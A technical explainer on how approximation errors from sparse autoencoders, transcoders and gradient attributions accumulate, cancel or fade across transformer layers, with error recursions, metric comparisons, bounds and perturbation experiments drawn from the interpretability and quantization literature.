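# How approximation errors build up when tracing a transformer's computation across many layers

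## The model, its approximation and the two sources of error

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how the network's internal numbers produce those probabilities. The network is too complex to interpret directly, so they work with approximations. They replace some of its layers with simpler functions whose parts a person can label, or they use gradients to estimate how strongly one part of the network affects another. Both methods are slightly wrong at each layer, and a large model has dozens of layers. An error at layer 3 becomes part of the input to layer 4 and every layer after it. The reliability of an explanation that runs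 from the first layer to the last therefore depends largely on how later layers change these errors.

### The transformer block and the residual stream

Most of the field now pictures the transformer as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it. At every token position the model holds one long vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the model stores for that token. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back:

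$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the stream at the start of step $l$, $\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales it, and $F_l$ is the layer's computation. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. An error added by one layer stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

A transformer block consists of two such steps, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) write out separately in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Attention first brings in information from other token positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position independently. After the last block, the model turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token (a logit), and the logits into probabilities.

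Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, call this design predominant in modern language models. They also describe hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams and mix them, and attention residuals, in which a layer takes a weighted blend of earlier layers' outputs. Developers have begun to use related designs in frontier models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. Errors propagate differently in those models, so the formulas below would need changes to apply to them.

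Much of the arithmetic in a block consists of matrix multiplications and sums, which are linear, so their effect on an error is exactly predictable. The difficulty comes from three nonlinear operations. In the MLP, each neuron applies a curved or kinked activation function to a weighted sum of its inputs. In attention, a softmax sets how much weight each earlier position gets. With those weights fixed, attention's output is linear in the normalized stream, but the weights themselves depend on the stream. Normalization divides the vector by a measure of its size, so an error in one component changes the scale of all the others.

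### Dictionaries and what they replace

Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. Researchers therefore train a dictionary, a much larger set of units called features, only a few of which are active on any given input. Many features match something a person can name.

The simplest dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

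$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f(x)$, almost all of them zero. The function $\sigma$ produces these zeros, either by setting everything below a learned threshold to zero (JumpReLU) or by keeping only the $k$ largest values (TopK). The decoder adds up one direction per active feature. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input $x$.

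A transcoder uses the same two equations with a different target. It receives the MLP's input and is trained to reproduce the MLP's output, so it approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only describes a vector the model has already computed. Dunefsky and colleagues train their transcoders to minimize $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on feature activity. When each layer has its own separate transcoder, the transcoders are called per-layer transcoders (PLTs), and their features write only to the output of their own layer.

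The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) drops that restriction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let a feature that reads the stream at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{l}_{enc}\,x^{l}), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W^{l'\to l}_{dec}\,a^{l'}$$

where $x^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and $\hat{y}^l$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. The sum makes CLTs expensive, since every pair of layers needs its own decoder. For the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, that comes to 666 decoder matrices. It also changes how errors travel, because a wrong activation at layer 3 enters the reconstruction of every later layer directly.

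To insert a dictionary into a running model, a researcher replaces the true vector at the chosen point with the dictionary's output, then runs the rest of the model. A transcoder's output replaces one term of the sum that makes up the residual stream, while the output of an SAE on the residual stream replaces the whole sum.

Researchers can also insert dictionaries at every MLP at once. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. Attention still runs as usual, but from the second layer on, each dictionary reads a stream that earlier dictionaries have altered. Ameisen and colleagues, however, trained their dictionaries only on streams from the original model.

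### Reconstruction error and linearization error

The reconstruction error is the true vector minus the dictionary's approximation of it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 1–15% of the variance for its SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M. The error exists on every input, whether or not anyone intervenes in the model.

Gradients bring in an error of another kind. Marks and colleagues compare sentences such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and take as their output quantity $m$ the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They want to know how much some internal activation $a$ contributes to the difference. The direct method is to run the model on the singular sentence while forcing $a$ to the value it has on the plural one. That takes a separate run for every activation, so they estimate the result from the slope:

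$$\underbrace{m(a_{patch}) - m(a_{clean})}_{\text{true effect}} \;\approx\; \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{clean}} \cdot (a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

Computing this estimate for all activations together takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The gap between the two sides is the linearization error, which arises because the model's response is curved and the gradient extends it as a straight line. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most features but too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream, which have the most layers after them. They switched to integrated gradients, which take the slope at several points between the two values.

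A toy model whose stream is a single number, with no normalization, shows how both errors arise and carry through later layers. The stream starts at 1. Layer 1 adds 1, layer 2 adds $h^2/2$, and layer 3 adds $h^2/8$, where $h$ is the layer's input.

| Stream after | Exact model | Layer 1 short by 0.1 | Every layer short by 0.1 | Layer 1's output removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1 |
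| Layer 2 | 4 | 3.71 | 3.61 | 1.50 |
| Layer 3 | 6 | 5.42 | 5.13 | 1.78 |

If a dictionary replaces layer 1 and outputs 0.9 instead of 1, the stream carries the 0.1 shortfall forward unchanged. Layer 2 is still exact, but it now receives 1.9 and adds 1.805 instead of 2. By the end, the shortfall has grown to 0.58. If dictionaries replace all three layers and each falls short by 0.1, the final value is 0.87 too low, nearly three times the sum of the individual errors. The error grows here because of how these particular layers respond to their inputs. A layer 2 that partly offset changes in its input would have shrunk the error.

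Estimating layer 1's contribution to the output from the gradient introduces error even in the exact model, with no dictionary. At the values of the original run, layer 2 triples a small change in its input and layer 3 doubles the result, so the gradient is 6. For the shortfall of 0.1, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.6, close to the true 0.58. Removing layer 1's whole output is a change of 1, for which the gradient predicts a drop of 6, down to zero, while the true drop is 4.22.

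A better dictionary would not close that gap, nor would a better way of taking gradients restore the missing 0.1. The two errors still interact, because the slopes depend on the stream's value. If the three shortfalls are constant, the gradient computed inside the replacement is about 5.5 instead of 6. Adding each shortfall back as a constant, as the local replacement model does, returns the stream to 2, 4 and 6 on this one input, but the layers are still just as curved.

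### Measuring the error, and what each measure can hide

Some measures in the table compare a true vector inside the model, $y$, with its reconstruction, $\hat{y}$. Others compare the next-token probabilities of the original model, $p$, with those of the altered model, $q$.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | $\mathbb{E}\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2 \,/\, \mathbb{E}\lVert y-\bar{y}\rVert^2$, with $\bar{y}$ the mean of $y$ over tokens |
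| Normalized squared error | $\mathbb{E}\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2 \,/\, \mathbb{E}\lVert y\rVert^2$ |
| Cosine similarity | $y\cdot\hat{y} \,/\, (\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert\hat{y}\rVert)$, averaged over tokens |
| Loss increase | Rise in the average of $-\log(\text{probability of the actual next token})$, in nats |
| KL divergence | $\sum_v p(v)\log\big(p(v)/q(v)\big)$ over the vocabulary, averaged over tokens |
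| Top-token agreement | Share of positions where $p$ and $q$ have the same most likely token |

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than always guessing the mean. Papers usually report one average over layers, which can hide large differences between them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B. The version with the same number of active features at every layer had an average FVU of 27.6%, but FVU was about 5–12% near the start, over 40% in the middle and under 4% at the very end. Before measuring, they also discarded tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of them the first token of a text, although a replacement model still has to process those tokens.

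The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) doesn't measure how an error affects later computation. McDougall and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Google's Gemma 3 models, but the residual-stream SAEs consistently increased the models' loss more. This is likely because a given percentage of the whole stream is a larger error than the same percentage of one layer's contribution.

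Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently, so the formulas are a more reliable guide. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats "normalized MSE" as another name for FVU, while other papers divide by the raw squared length, as in the table. The choice matters when the vectors share a large mean. If the squared length of that mean is three times the variance, an FVU of 40% corresponds to a normalized squared error of 10% for the same dictionary. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports a third version, a ratio of unsquared lengths.

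"Explained variance" needs the same care, because percentages from different papers may not be comparable if the formulas differ. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes it from the variance of the error, which subtracts the error's own mean, so a dictionary whose reconstruction was off by the same vector on every token would get a perfect score. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists an older explained-variance formula, labelled incorrect, among its metrics.

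Cosine similarity ignores length, and high values make a reconstruction look more accurate than it is. A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.9 to the true vector still misses at least 19% of the true vector's squared length, even at the best possible scale; at 0.8 it misses at least 36%. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to their error-corrected model and the original, the direction of the effect in the two models diverged gradually over successive layers, but its size in the error-corrected model could be very inaccurate.

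Measurements at the model's output capture how later layers affect an earlier error. *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaces the MLPs of an image generator, explains that such measurements are useful because small errors in each block can compound into a visibly different image, so good scores for individual blocks do not show that the replacements work together.

The most common output measure is the increase in loss, averaged over the tokens of the actual text, so tokens that the altered model predicts better offset those it predicts worse. Some papers convert this increase into "loss recovered", which *SAEBench* (2025) defines as the share of the loss increase from setting the activation to zero that the approximation avoids. Zeroing can raise the loss so much that nearly any approximation scores well. If zeroing raised the loss from 3 to 10 nats, a dictionary that raised it to 3.14 would score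 98%.

KL divergence compares the altered model's predictions with the original's rather than with the text, so gains on some tokens cannot cancel losses on others. Its average can still hide a few tokens on which the prediction has changed completely. Top-token agreement is easy to understand but coarse, because a tiny error can change the top token when two are nearly tied, while a large error can leave a confident prediction in place. It also depends heavily on which tokens are tested. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, and the replacement model matched the original's top token only 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with under 80% confidence, so agreement would presumably be higher on easier tokens.

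Researchers usually use all six measures to compare the two models on ordinary, undisturbed text. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT could have zero error on its training data and still have learned a different function from the original's. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to transcoders having a different form from the network they imitate, which makes it hard to predict what the network will do on other kinds of text. Mechanistic faithfulness is a separate property, which a replacement has if it also reacts to changes as the original does. Testing it requires disturbing both models and comparing the results.

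## Predicting how an error grows, adds or fades with depth

The toy model's method of tracking errors also works for a real transformer, except that the stream is a vector with thousands of entries and the slopes are matrices. A researcher can use it to estimate the total error in advance. The estimate depends on the size of each new error, how later layers respond to it and, just as much, whether errors from different layers point in the same direction.

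### The error recursion

Let $G_l(h) = F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$ be everything that layer $l$ adds to the stream, and $\hat G_l$ the approximation that replaces it. The accumulated deviation $d^{(l)} = \hat h^{(l)} - h^{(l)}$ is the altered stream minus the original one at the start of layer $l$. Subtracting one model's update from the other's, then adding and subtracting $G_l(\hat h^{(l)})$, gives

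$$d^{(l+1)} = d^{(l)} + \underbrace{G_l(\hat h^{(l)}) - G_l(h^{(l)})}_{\text{response to the inherited deviation}} + \underbrace{\hat G_l(\hat h^{(l)}) - G_l(\hat h^{(l)})}_{\text{new error } e^{(l)}}$$

For a small deviation, the response is close to $J^{(l)} d^{(l)}$, where the Jacobian $J^{(l)}$ is the matrix of derivatives of $G_l$ at the original stream. Collecting what this straight-line estimate misses in a remainder $r^{(l)}$ turns the equation into a recursion:

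$$d^{(l+1)} = (I + J^{(l)})\,d^{(l)} + e^{(l)} + r^{(l)}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which carries the old deviation forward unchanged. The term $J^{(l)} d^{(l)}$ is the layer's response to that deviation, which is present even at layers that haven't been replaced. The new error $e^{(l)}$ is the reconstruction error with its sign flipped, and $r^{(l)}$ shrinks with the square of the deviation.

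In this form, $e^{(l)}$ is the dictionary's error on the altered stream, while the usual per-layer scores are computed on the original stream. Using those scores requires splitting the difference the other way, with the error on the original stream and the Jacobian of the replacement instead of the original layer. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) uses this split to analyze quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Much of the evidence on error growth comes from quantized models, or from pruned ones with some weights deleted. Their errors have a different source but follow the same recursion.

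Attention moves information between tokens, so an error at one token can reach later ones, and $d^{(l)}$ has to hold the deviations at all positions. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) splits an attention head's response to a disturbance into two parts. The first comes from the disturbance changing the attention weights, and the second comes from fixed weights mixing the disturbed vectors. Freezing attention patterns, as the local replacement model does, removes the first part.

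Applying the recursion repeatedly from an undisturbed start, and leaving out the remainders, gives the total after $L$ layers:

$$d^{(L+1)} \approx \sum_{l=1}^{L} (I+J^{(L)})\,(I+J^{(L-1)})\cdots(I+J^{(l+1)})\;e^{(l)}$$

The last layer's error reaches the end of the residual stream unchanged, while the first layer's error passes through $L-1$ factors. Multiplying out these factors gives one term for each route an error can take: straight along the stream, through any one later layer, through any two, and so on. In a 24-layer model, an error at the first layer has $2^{23}$ such routes, about 8 million.

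In the toy model, the factors for layers 2 and 3 are 3 and 2, so the three shortfalls of 0.1 contribute 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to the final error, for a total of 0.9. The actual error is 0.87, and the remainders account for the difference of 0.03.

### Three regimes over 24 layers

Nobody wants to multiply out full Jacobians for every prompt, so it helps to follow only the length of the deviation. Let $\Delta u^{(l)}$ be the total error in what layer $l$ adds, counting both its new error and its response to the old ones. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, start from an exact identity:

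$$\lVert d^{(l+1)}\rVert^2 = \lVert d^{(l)}\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta u^{(l)}\rVert^2 + 2\,\langle d^{(l)}, \Delta u^{(l)}\rangle$$

The final term, an inner product, is positive when the added error points along the inherited one, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when they oppose each other.

Suppose each of $L$ layers introduces a new error of length $\varepsilon$ and later layers don't change it. If the errors are unrelated, they are nearly perpendicular, as random directions in thousands of dimensions almost always are. Their squared lengths then add, so the total error has length about $\varepsilon\sqrt{L}$. If the errors all point the same way, their lengths add and the total is $\varepsilon L$.

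Later layers may also stretch or shrink the error $d$ they inherit. The factor by which each layer does so is its gain, $g = \lVert (I+J)d\rVert / \lVert d\rVert$. If the gain is constant and not equal to one, aligned errors form a geometric series. The table gives results for 24 layers that each add an error of 0.05, measured as a fraction of the stream's length, which stays constant.

| Errors from different layers | Gain per layer | Formula | Total after 24 layers |
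|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | $\varepsilon\sqrt{L}$ | 0.245 |
| Aligned | 1 | $\varepsilon L$ | 1.2 |
| Aligned | 1.1 | $\varepsilon\,(g^L-1)/(g-1)$ | 4.42 |
| Aligned | 0.9 | $\varepsilon\,(1-g^L)/(1-g)$ | 0.46 |
| Unrelated | 1.1 | $\varepsilon\sqrt{(g^{2L}-1)/(g^2-1)}$ | 1.07 |
| Unrelated | 0.9 | $\varepsilon\sqrt{(1-g^{2L})/(1-g^2)}$ | 0.11 |

So the same dictionaries, with the same score at every layer, can give totals that differ by a factor of about 40. The gain also determines which layers are worth improving. For aligned errors with a gain of 1.1, the first 12 layers cause 76% of the final error. With a gain of 0.9, the last 12 cause 78%, and the total would stay below 0.5 at any depth.

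Real errors are rarely perfectly aligned or perfectly unrelated, and even slight alignment can increase the total substantially. If every pair of errors has cosine similarity $c$ and the gain is one, the total is $\varepsilon\sqrt{L(1+(L-1)c)}$. A cosine of 0.1 raises the total from 0.245, its value for unrelated errors, to 0.445. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) makes the related point that in quantized models the variances of the layers' errors add, but a structured bias keeps accumulating with depth.

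Errors also cancel in at least one setting. Chen and colleagues stored the weights of Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, in a four-bit format, and did the same to a copy with random weights. The relative error in the weights was nearly identical in the two models, but the final deviation was 5.5 times longer in the random one. In the random model, the inner-product term was at most 0.16% of the squared added error at any layer, so the added errors were effectively unrelated to the inherited ones. The deviation still grew as about the 0.8 power of depth, faster than the square root of depth, presumably because $\Delta u$ includes each layer's response to a deviation that keeps growing.

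In the pretrained model, the term was mostly negative, and over the first 48 layers it cancelled half of the squared error that the layers added. To test whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues rotated each error added in layers 17–48 to be perpendicular to the inherited error, keeping its length the same. The final relative error rose 2.94-fold. When they instead flipped the opposing errors to reinforce the inherited error, it rose 8.41-fold. However, these are quantization errors, and a dictionary's errors may point in very different directions.

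Published results on compressed models also differ on the gain. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) found that in OPT-2.7B, the relative error from quantizing a single early layer stayed about the same through later layers, which means a gain near one. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) describes an "explosion" of error in pruned models, but its theorem shows only that a larger error at one layer raises a lower bound on the error at the next, which can be true even when errors fade. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that layers attenuate, preserve and amplify errors, with weaker amplification in larger models. A gain measured in one model is therefore a poor predictor of the gain in another.

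### Why worst-case bounds are far too loose

A guarantee would be better than an estimate, and the recursion seems to offer one. Let $K_m$ be the Lipschitz constant of layer $m$, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify the difference between any two inputs. Taking lengths throughout gives

$$\lVert d^{(L+1)}\rVert \;\le\; \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert e^{(l)}\rVert \prod_{m=l+1}^{L} (1+K_m)$$

*Activation Sensitivity* proves a bound of this type for quantized transformers, but the bound is very large. Even if each layer could at most double an error in the stream ($K = 1$), the product would reach about 8 million for an error at the first of 24 layers.

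Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, show how large these bounds can get in practice. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so they modified the architecture and constrained the weights to make a bound computable. Their 145-million-parameter transformer matched an ordinary model's accuracy of 39% only with a bound of $10^{264}$, but its largest activation over 393,000 tokens was 160. When they forced the bound below 10, accuracy fell to 21%.

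The bound is loose partly because it ignores signs. A layer with $J = 0.5I$ and one with $J = -0.5I$ both have $K = 0.5$, so both contribute a factor of 1.5 to the bound. Over 24 layers, the first kind multiplies an error by about 17,000, while the second shrinks it to less than a ten-millionth of its original size.

Direction accounts for even more of the overestimate. The norm of a matrix is its stretch along the direction it stretches most, and errors seldom point that way. Suppose $I+J$ stretches one direction of a 4,096-dimensional stream 30-fold and leaves the rest alone. A randomly oriented error grows by about 10% in root-mean-square terms. If its orientation stayed random at every layer, 24 such layers would multiply it by about 11, while the product of norms is about $3\times10^{35}$. Jaca and colleagues therefore report both the norm and the mean squared stretch $\lVert J\rVert_F^2/D$,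 where $D$ is the stream's dimension and $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

One option is to consider only inputs that occur in practice. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) uses the largest Jacobian norm found in a dataset to approximate the true maximum. It applies a similar sum to errors across generated tokens instead of layers. The amplification factor can still grow exponentially, although in trained transformers it decayed across steps.

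In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) replace each layer's Lipschitz factor with the measured growth in the residual stream's norm at that layer. The product of these growth factors stays below 530 for models of up to 7 billion parameters. But a layer can enlarge an error by a different factor than it enlarges the stream, and they rightly call the result a diagnostic, not a guarantee.

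Worst-case bounds on approximation error can be too loose to be useful even for a single layer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove accuracy guarantees for one-layer, attention-only transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. Simplifying a product of matrices as a whole caused little error. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the bound was orders of magnitude above the true error and guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to compound. If so, tight guarantees for deep models may be out of reach even where the errors are harmless. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that no bound on transcoder error carries through to the attributions that Dunefsky and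 colleagues compute between transcoder features.

### What normalization does as the stream grows

Each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, so the absolute length of a deviation is the wrong thing to watch. For RMSNorm, the common variant that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, Jaca and colleagues write the Jacobian as

$$J_{\mathrm{Norm}} = \frac{1}{S}\left(I - \frac{h h^{\top}}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right), \qquad S = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{D}}$$

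The bracket removes the part of a deviation that lies along the stream, because that part only changes the stream's length, which normalization discards. The residual connection still carries this part forward, so it can matter later if other layers change the stream's direction. The factor $1/S$ divides the rest of the deviation by the stream's size. If the stream doubles in length and the deviation stays the same, the error in the next layer's input halves.

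*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) states that what the next block computes depends far more on the stream's direction than on its scale. The useful measure of error is therefore the relative deviation $\lVert d\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$, the length of the error divided by the length of the stream. Each layer multiplies this ratio by the error's growth factor divided by the stream's. For example, the relative gain can be 0.9 per layer when the error's length stays the same and the stream grows by 11% per layer.

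Basu and colleagues measured an extreme case in GPT-2 Small. They disturbed the embeddings and found that the first layer cut the squared relative deviation to a quarter. The same layer increased the residual stream's norm about 11-fold, so the deviation itself grew about 5.5-fold. They conclude that relative errors shrink mainly because the stream grows faster than the errors do. The layers themselves can respond strongly to a disturbance, with Jacobian norms between about 300 and 13,000.

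Relative deviation can also hide large errors. Transformers often develop massive activations, a handful of stream entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones, usually at the first token. Because these entries dominate the length of $h$, the deviation at such a position can look negligible even if all the ordinary entries are badly wrong.

### When the second-order terms take over

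The remainder $r^{(l)}$ grows with the square of the deviation $d$, while the linear response grows in proportion to $d$. In layer 2 of the toy model, the linear response is $2d$ and the remainder is $d^2/2$, so the remainder is 2.5% of the linear response when $d = 0.1$ and 25% when $d = 1$. The two are equal when $d = 4$, which is twice the size of the layer's input.

Real models respond almost linearly to small disturbances. Jaca and colleagues disturbed one token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the deviation in the middle layers grew as the 0.993 power of the initial disturbance (exact linearity would give 1). In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a single layer's Jacobian was off by about 5% for perturbations of up to a tenth of a reference vector.

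Normalization on its own gives a rough idea of where this breaks down. If a deviation is perpendicular to the stream and has relative size $R$, the original stream's share of the normalized vector falls by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1+R^2}$. The linear formula predicts no fall at all. For the four main cases in the 24-layer table:

| Relative deviation $R$ | Loss that the linear formula misses |
|---|---|
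| 0.245 | 3% |
| 0.46 | 9% |
| 1.2 | 36% |
| 4.42 | 78% |

The linear estimate is thus reasonable for the unrelated errors but poor once the aligned errors together are as large as the stream itself. The 4.42 means that the altered model no longer follows the original computation, but it is not a reliable forecast, because the geometric growth would stop earlier. Two RMS-normalized vectors can differ by at most twice their common length, which limits how differently a layer can respond to them. Once layers reach that limit, the deviation can grow only linearly.

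Thresholds are a separate difficulty. No expansion in small deviations holds across the point where a JumpReLU feature switches on.

### Bounds proved for multi-layer sparse coding

There is one setting close to stacked dictionaries in which researchers have proved how errors travel from layer to layer. In multi-layer sparse coding, a signal $x$ is a combination of a few columns of a dictionary $D_1$, the list of coefficients is itself a combination of a few columns of $D_2$, and so on:

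$$x = D_1\gamma_1, \quad \gamma_1 = D_2\gamma_2, \quad \ldots, \quad \gamma_{k-1} = D_k\gamma_k$$

Each $\gamma_i$ has at most $s_i$ nonzero entries. The task is to recover all of them from a noisy signal $y = x + \eta$. Aberdam, Sulam and Elad (2018), in *Multi-Layer Sparse Coding*, adapt an earlier stability theorem to general dictionaries. If the noise has length at most $\epsilon$, any solution $\hat\gamma_i$ that fits the signal and the model satisfies

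$$\lVert \gamma_i - \hat\gamma_i\rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\epsilon^2 \prod_{j=1}^{i} \frac{1}{1-(2s_j-1)\,\mu(D_j)}$$

where the coherence $\mu(D_j)$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two columns of $D_j$. The theorem requires $s_j < \tfrac12(1+1/\mu(D_j))$, which keeps every denominator positive. With more than one nonzero entry per layer and some overlap between columns, every factor exceeds one, so the bound grows geometrically although all the noise enters at the start. For a coherence of 0.01 and 10 nonzero entries, the permitted error grows by a factor of 1.11 per layer, close to the 1.1 case in the 24-layer example. With 50 nonzero entries, it grows 10-fold per layer.

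Aberdam and colleagues regard such worst-case results as very loose. They therefore also analyse random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and an "oracle" that already knows which entries are nonzero. Estimating one layer after another, the oracle's average squared error is at most

$$\sigma^2 s_i\,\frac{1}{1-\delta_1}\prod_{j=2}^{i}\frac{s_{j-1}/n_{j-1}+\delta'_j}{(1-\delta_j)^2}$$

Here $s_{j-1}/n_{j-1}$ is the fraction of nonzero entries in the previous layer, and the constants $\delta_j$ and $\delta'_j$ are small when small sets of dictionary columns are close to perpendicular. The factor multiplying the bound at each layer can be well below one. If a tenth of the entries are nonzero and the constants are 0.05, it is about 0.17, because the oracle is given the positions of the zero entries and discards the noise there. In the same model, then, the error can grow geometrically in the worst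 case and shrink geometrically in a favourable average case.

Neither bound applies directly to a replacement model, because both assume exactly sparse signals, known dictionaries and noise only at the input, while transcoders approximate nonlinear layers and each adds its own error. The first theorem's condition on coherence is also strict. A dictionary of 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.015 however evenly its features are spread, so the theorem allows at most 33 active features. If even one pair of features has a cosine of 0.5, the limit falls to one active feature.

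## Measuring growth and damping in trained transformers

Gains differ so much between models that a researcher who needs a growth rate has to measure it in the model under study. This takes only two runs per prompt, but the result depends on the size, direction and location of the disturbance. Differences in these choices explain much of the apparent disagreement in the literature.

### Perturb, rerun and subtract

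We run the model on a prompt and save the stream $h^{(l)}$ at every layer. We run it again on the same prompt, but add a chosen vector $\delta$ to the stream at one layer and one token position, and save the new streams $\hat h^{(l)}$. The difference $d^{(l)} = \hat h^{(l)} - h^{(l)}$ is the deviation in the error recursion, except that all of it comes from one known error. We repeat this for at least a few dozen prompts and plot the median and spread across prompts against depth.

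| Quantity to plot | Formula | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | $\lVert d^{(l)}\rVert$ | A fall means that later layers cancelled part of the deviation |
| Relative length | $\lVert d^{(l)}\rVert / \lVert h^{(l)}\rVert$ | Roughly the error in the next layer's normalized input |
| Alignment with the stream | $\cos(d^{(l)}, h^{(l)})$ | Near 1 or −1, normalization removes most of the deviation |
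| Alignment with the start | $\cos(d^{(l)}, \delta)$ | Near 0, the layers' responses have swamped the original disturbance |

The perturbation can be too small for its effect to be measured. Jaca and colleagues found that below a certain size, the deviation stopped shrinking with the perturbation because 16-bit rounding added a constant error. The perturbation can also be so large that the response is no longer proportional to it. Testing several sizes shows both limits, and the sizes should include the length of the dictionary errors that the trace will contain.

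Adding a vector usually lengthens the stream as well as turning it. To keep the length fixed, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the activation $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ toward the chosen direction $v$:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a\rVert\,\frac{v_\perp}{\lVert v_\perp\rVert}$$

Here $v_\perp$ is the part of $v$ perpendicular to $a$. A rotation of 30° moves the activation by about half its own length.

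A perturbation's direction can matter even more than its size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the effect on the output by KL divergence and found that it differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the most and least responsive directions. A random vector is the easiest control, but it spreads its length evenly over thousands of dimensions, while real activations vary far more in some dimensions than in others. Their stricter control, the average of 30 differences between randomly paired real activations, has the covariance of the data but no particular meaning.

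The third option is to use feature directions, which can come from an SAE's decoder or from the mean difference between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The sign of the perturbation also matters. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Jack Lindsey that removing an SAE feature hurt a model's performance significantly more than doubling the feature's activation, although both change the stream by the same amount. For a trace, the most relevant direction is the dictionary's reconstruction error, which may not behave like any of these substitutes.

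Disturbing an earlier layer leaves more later layers to respond, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturb layer 2 by default and measure at the second-to-last layer. They avoid the final layer because it is known to behave atypically. The deviation's route depends on the token position where it is measured. At the disturbed token, it travels along the residual connection, whereas at later tokens all of it has arrived through attention.

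### Weak and strong disturbances

Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, tested a wide range of perturbation sizes on Gemma-2-2B, and also tested Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL. The input was a sequence of 64 random tokens, repeated once. Luick shortened one token's embedding by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and recorded the resulting deviation at every later token and layer. For $\varepsilon$ below 0.1, the length of the deviation was proportional to $\varepsilon$ throughout the model.

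That linear range is probably wider than it would be for other kinds of error. Normalization discards a vector's length, so a shortened embedding gives the first attention layer almost the same input. The error starts to matter only when the layer adds an output of normal size to the shortened vector, because the sum then points in a different direction than it would have without the error. A 10% error perpendicular to the residual stream would disturb the model more.

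Luick followed the response at the token where the model can use the repetition, 63 positions after the disturbed token. In Gemma-2-2B, the response grew gradually with depth, jumped at the attention outputs of layers 6 and 22, and rose sharply in the last two layers, mainly through the MLPs. Luick's measure of how far the residual stream had turned showed the two jumps but not the final rise, presumably because the stream lengthened along with the deviation.

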